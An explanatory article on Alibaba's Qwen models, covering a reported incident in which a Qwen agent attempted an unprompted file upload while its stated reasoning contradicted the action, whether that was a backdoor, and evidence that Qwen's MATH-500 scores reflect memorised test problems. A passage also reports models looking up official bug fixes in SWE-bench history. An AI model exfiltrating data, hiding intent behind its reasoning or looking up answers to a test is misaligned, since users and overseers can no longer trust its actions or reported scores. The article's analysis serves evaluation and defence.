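### Is there evidence of a backdoor?

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that someone planted and that appears only under certain conditions. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour it found was a backdoor or a habit left over from training, but most of the evidence favours a leftover habit. Developers train agents by having them practise on simulated computers, and Alibaba would naturally run these on Alibaba Cloud. A model that had uploaded many files to Alibaba's storage during training might occasionally do so again where it makes no sense. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had also picked up odd habits in training.

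To test whether the address had been planted, the security company Check Point replayed the command 64 times from just before the destination (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A crude backdoor with one fixed address would have produced the same destination far more often. Swapping the order of two common download tools in an earlier command also changed how often the model went on to write a network command, which suggests that the model was responding to incidental details of the text.

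Wes points out that these replays begin after the model has already started a command. They therefore can't show how often Qwen decides to upload something unprompted, which matters more to a company deciding whether to use it. They also can't rule out a subtler backdoor, since a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger may never appear in testing. But the same limit applies to every model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including American ones, so suspicion of Alibaba needs more evidence than that.

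No one had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to a Rest of World report summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). One initial sceptic who reviewed the records of Cohere's incident found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted anything.

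A company running Qwen as an agent needs the same precautions whether the upload was deliberate or accidental. Cornelißen recommends blocking outgoing connections by default, allowing only those the task needs, and logging every command, including blocked ones. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough, because in this case it contradicted the action. Someone who only chats with Qwen, without giving it tools or a network connection, faces little risk from this fault.

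### What has Alibaba done about safety?

Alibaba tests its models for harmful answers. Its 2024 technical report on Qwen2 compared the largest chat model with GPT-4 and an open model from the French company Mistral on requests involving illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy. Qwen2 gave a smaller share of harmful answers than Mistral's model and did about as well as GPT-4 or slightly better. Tests like these measure a model as Alibaba released it, not how it behaves after someone alters the weights.

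In September 2025 the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that check other models' inputs and outputs. They sort text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", so each operator can decide how strict to be. They cover 119 languages and dialects. One version checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard to train a small Qwen3 model to answer more safely without refusing more often.

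Qwen3Guard can help a company keep its chatbot from producing harmful output, but it can't stop someone who wants that output, because they can run Qwen without it. Its categories of unsafe content include "politically sensitive topics", which Alibaba defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. That definition is narrower than Chinese censorship, but a foreign company that installs the filter would still be relying on Alibaba's training to decide which claims about history are false.

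Alibaba was also one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary AI safety commitments in December 2024, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to set up safety teams. Alibaba was not among the 16 companies that first signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, although another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was.

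The company has said much less about the specific accusations. It was not immediately available for comment outside business hours when Cohere published its findings, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). VentureBeat and The Register had received no answer by the next day, and no later reply to Cohere or Hirundo has come to light. Alibaba could probably settle part of the Cohere dispute by disclosing whether its training environments used storage addresses like the one in the test.

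## Do Qwen's benchmark scores measure ability or memory?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score should predict how well it will do on questions it has never seen. Benchmark contamination makes that prediction unreliable, because a model can score well by remembering test questions that were in its training data. The case against Qwen rests mostly on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a larger collection published in 2021.

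### A model that improved on random rewards

The suspicion grew out of an experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but replaced the automatic check with a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Even rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

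Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the Qwen model already had. Meta's Llama models and OLMo, an American model family with public training data, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. The difference was awkward for the many other researchers who had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen.

Part of the gain may reflect an unfairly low starting score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's official chat formatting around the question and 72.2% without it. The model trained on coin tosses ended at about 71%, so it may mostly have learned to handle the formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected to several such results on similar grounds, arguing that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves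 without training. These findings don't establish whether the 72% came from ability or memory.

### Completing questions from their opening words

To test for memorization, Wu and colleagues cut off each MATH-500 problem partway through and let the model continue it. They counted how often it reproduced the missing words exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama instead generated a question about divisors.

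The table gives the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem, along with their scores on the full questions.

| Test | Model | Completes the question exactly | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
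| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The gap between 53.6% and 2.4% exaggerates the difference between the two families, because this Llama is a base model that could hardly answer the full questions either. Llama's chat version got 43.6% of the full questions right and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so some problems are guessable or Llama has memorised a few too. Even so, with 40% of the text removed, Qwen kept about three quarters of its score and the Llama chat model kept about a third.

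On partial problems from LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.0%. That drop is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because Qwen solved only 7% of those problems even when given the full text.

AIME, an American mathematics competition, allows a fairer comparison because its 2024 problems were published before the model and its 2025 problems after. Given the full text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 of the 30 from 2024 and 5 of the 30 from 2025. Given only the first 40%, it still solved 4 from 2024 but none from 2025. These samples are tiny, but together with the exact completions they leave little doubt that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the older problems.

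### Problems that no model could have seen

Contamination of MATH-500 doesn't by itself explain why random rewards helped, so Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The problems use whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers, and each takes 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

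The correct answers often run to many decimal places, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never have been positive. Instead, each response started with 1 point and lost up to half a point for its absolute error and up to half a point for its error relative to the correct answer.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when the researchers inverted the rewards.

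They also proposed how noise could bring out memorised answers. The training algorithm limits how far an update can move each token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the starting value, a token that starts at 85% has a lower limit of 68% and an upper limit of 102%. Its probability can fall to the lower limit, where the algorithm pushes it back up, but it can't reach the upper one because no probability exceeds 100%. Random nudges therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier. This doesn't happen to a token that starts at 50%, because it can reach both limits. Memorised answers start out likely, so the effect would be strongest for them.

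Chen, Li and colleagues dispute that mechanism in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They found that the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen's training, and that accuracy often rose after they removed it. Shao and colleagues had found that runs without the limit gained or lost accuracy by chance.

### Qwen's habit of reasoning in Python

Shao and colleagues argued instead that random rewards brought out the model's useful habit of reasoning in Python code. Before the extra training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, predicted the program's output correctly to 15 decimal places, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

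Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues then instructed the model to begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while a Llama chat model's score fell from 36.8% to 15.2% under the same instruction.

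The Python habit can't fully explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, rewards for correct formatting stopped helping, as expected, but rewards for wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, also did worse with code than without it and gained mostly by using less of it.

The Python and memory explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues found Python in some of Qwen's solutions to truncated problems, so the model may have learned the code along with the questions. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which suggests it had learned a method and not just an answer. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems as a different story.

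### Which explanation fits best?

If leaked questions fully explained the gains, random rewards would help only on tests that were in the model's training data. If the rewards bring out existing skills, they should also help on new problems and in other model families, provided the model is already fairly good at the task.

The results on RandomCalculation and AIME 2025 favour the leakage explanation. On AIME 2025, rewards other than correct ones changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But both benchmarks are hard for the model, so the skill explanation would also predict small gains.

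Evidence of recall also appears inside the model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before training on spurious rewards and right afterwards. On MATH-500, training made the model more confident of the right answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions. Llama and OLMo became less confident of the right answers and also got worse at predicting the questions.

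Yan and colleagues traced the recall to a few middle layers of the network and built a detector for it. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions but none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. When they partly suppressed the activity behind the recall, the model could no longer solve 19 of the 128 questions. This is good evidence that some of the gain came from memory, but the researchers had assumed that every newly solved question had leaked, and the model still solved most of them. Two of the researchers work at Alibaba.

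Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found gains on some logic tasks even though neither of the two models tested could complete the tasks' text from memory. On one set, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and a Llama chat model's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Some of Qwen's improvement probably came from better formatting, since rewarding the format alone added 10 points. On cipher puzzles, where both models started below 10%, random rewards made them slightly worse, but correct rewards still helped.

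Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got large gains from random rewards in OLMo, which earlier studies had found mostly unresponsive. They tested it on newly generated maths problems. In one experiment, they replaced the practice questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Best runs overstate the typical gain. In another experiment, one model's best run reached 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Still, leaked test problems can't explain a large gain on problems that didn't exist when the model was trained.

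Chen and colleagues also got gains from a Llama model trained on another model's answers. This is weaker evidence against leakage, because they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama and the model that supplied the answers.

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The evidence for contamination is much stronger than the evidence that it caused the whole gain. Qwen2.5 had probably memorised many MATH-500 problems, and random rewards probably brought out some of those memories along with better formatting and real skills. For someone choosing a model, the contamination matters more than the cause of the gains, because it means Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score overstates how well it would do on similar unseen problems.

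### Accident or cheating?

None of these experiments shows that Alibaba deliberately trained on test questions. The problems and their solutions appear all over the web, including on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a company that collects trillions of words will pick them up unless it filters them out.

Alibaba says it filtered its training data to remove text that overlapped with benchmark tests. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes "13-gram matching", which looks for runs of 13 words that a training text shares with a test, ignoring punctuation and symbols. Alibaba checked the data for the first phase of training against tests including MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from, and checked later data against a longer list. It also removed official MATH practice problems that closely resembled test problems. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a stricter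 filter for the programming models, which removed any training text that shared 10 consecutive words with a test.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word, which should not have been possible if the maths filter worked as described. Some copies must have got through. Word matching can miss translated, reworded or differently typeset problems, and very short problems may not contain 13 words. The failure looks more like carelessness or a weak filter than fraud, but outsiders can't rule out fraud without seeing the data.

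Researchers are unlikely to see Qwen's training data. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, a 2025 assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company zero for disclosure of how it acquired its data, which public datasets it used, how it crawled the web and how it processed the data. Alibaba received credit for stating the amount of data and explaining its use of text generated by other models. Anyone can search OLMo's published training data for a test question, but researchers have to infer what was in Qwen's data from what the model can reproduce.

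Leaked test problems could also have reached Qwen3 through machine-written text. Alibaba used earlier models, including Qwen2.5-Math, to write part of Qwen3's training data. A model that had memorised test problems might have reproduced them in that data, perhaps in wording that a filter would miss. The Qwen3 technical report, as Stanford quotes it, describes removing answers that looked too similar to test items, but only from a small set of examples used late in training.

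### Two disputes that were not about memory

In July 2025, Alibaba reported that an updated Qwen3 model had scored 41.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, could not reproduce the score on either its public puzzles or a set it keeps mostly private. Simple memorisation doesn't explain this well, because a model that had memorised the public puzzles should have done well on them for ARC Prize too. The two sides may have used different prompts or marked the answers differently, or Alibaba may have made a mistake. Either way, the 41.8% isn't reliable evidence of the model's ability.

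The second dispute concerned SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Some of the project copies used in the test still contained their later history, including the official fixes. Qwen3-Coder and a Claude model from Anthropic both searched that history and found some of the fixes. This was mainly a flaw in the test, because the answers were in the test environment and not in the models' weights. It still inflated the scores, because a model working on a new bug would have no official fix to look up.

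### What about newer models?

The contamination continued into Qwen3. Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen3-14B-Base could complete the rest exactly for 43.6% of MATH-500 problems and none from AIME 2025. Its chat version completed only 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems. The chat model may still have memorized the same problems, since training a model to answer users also makes it less likely to continue an unfinished question.

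That makes the test much less useful for the closed Qwen4-Max, where a low completion rate would prove little. Outsiders can still compare its scores on two editions of the same competition, one from before its training and one from after its launch. A large drop on the newer edition would suggest memorization, unless that year's problems were also harder for other models.
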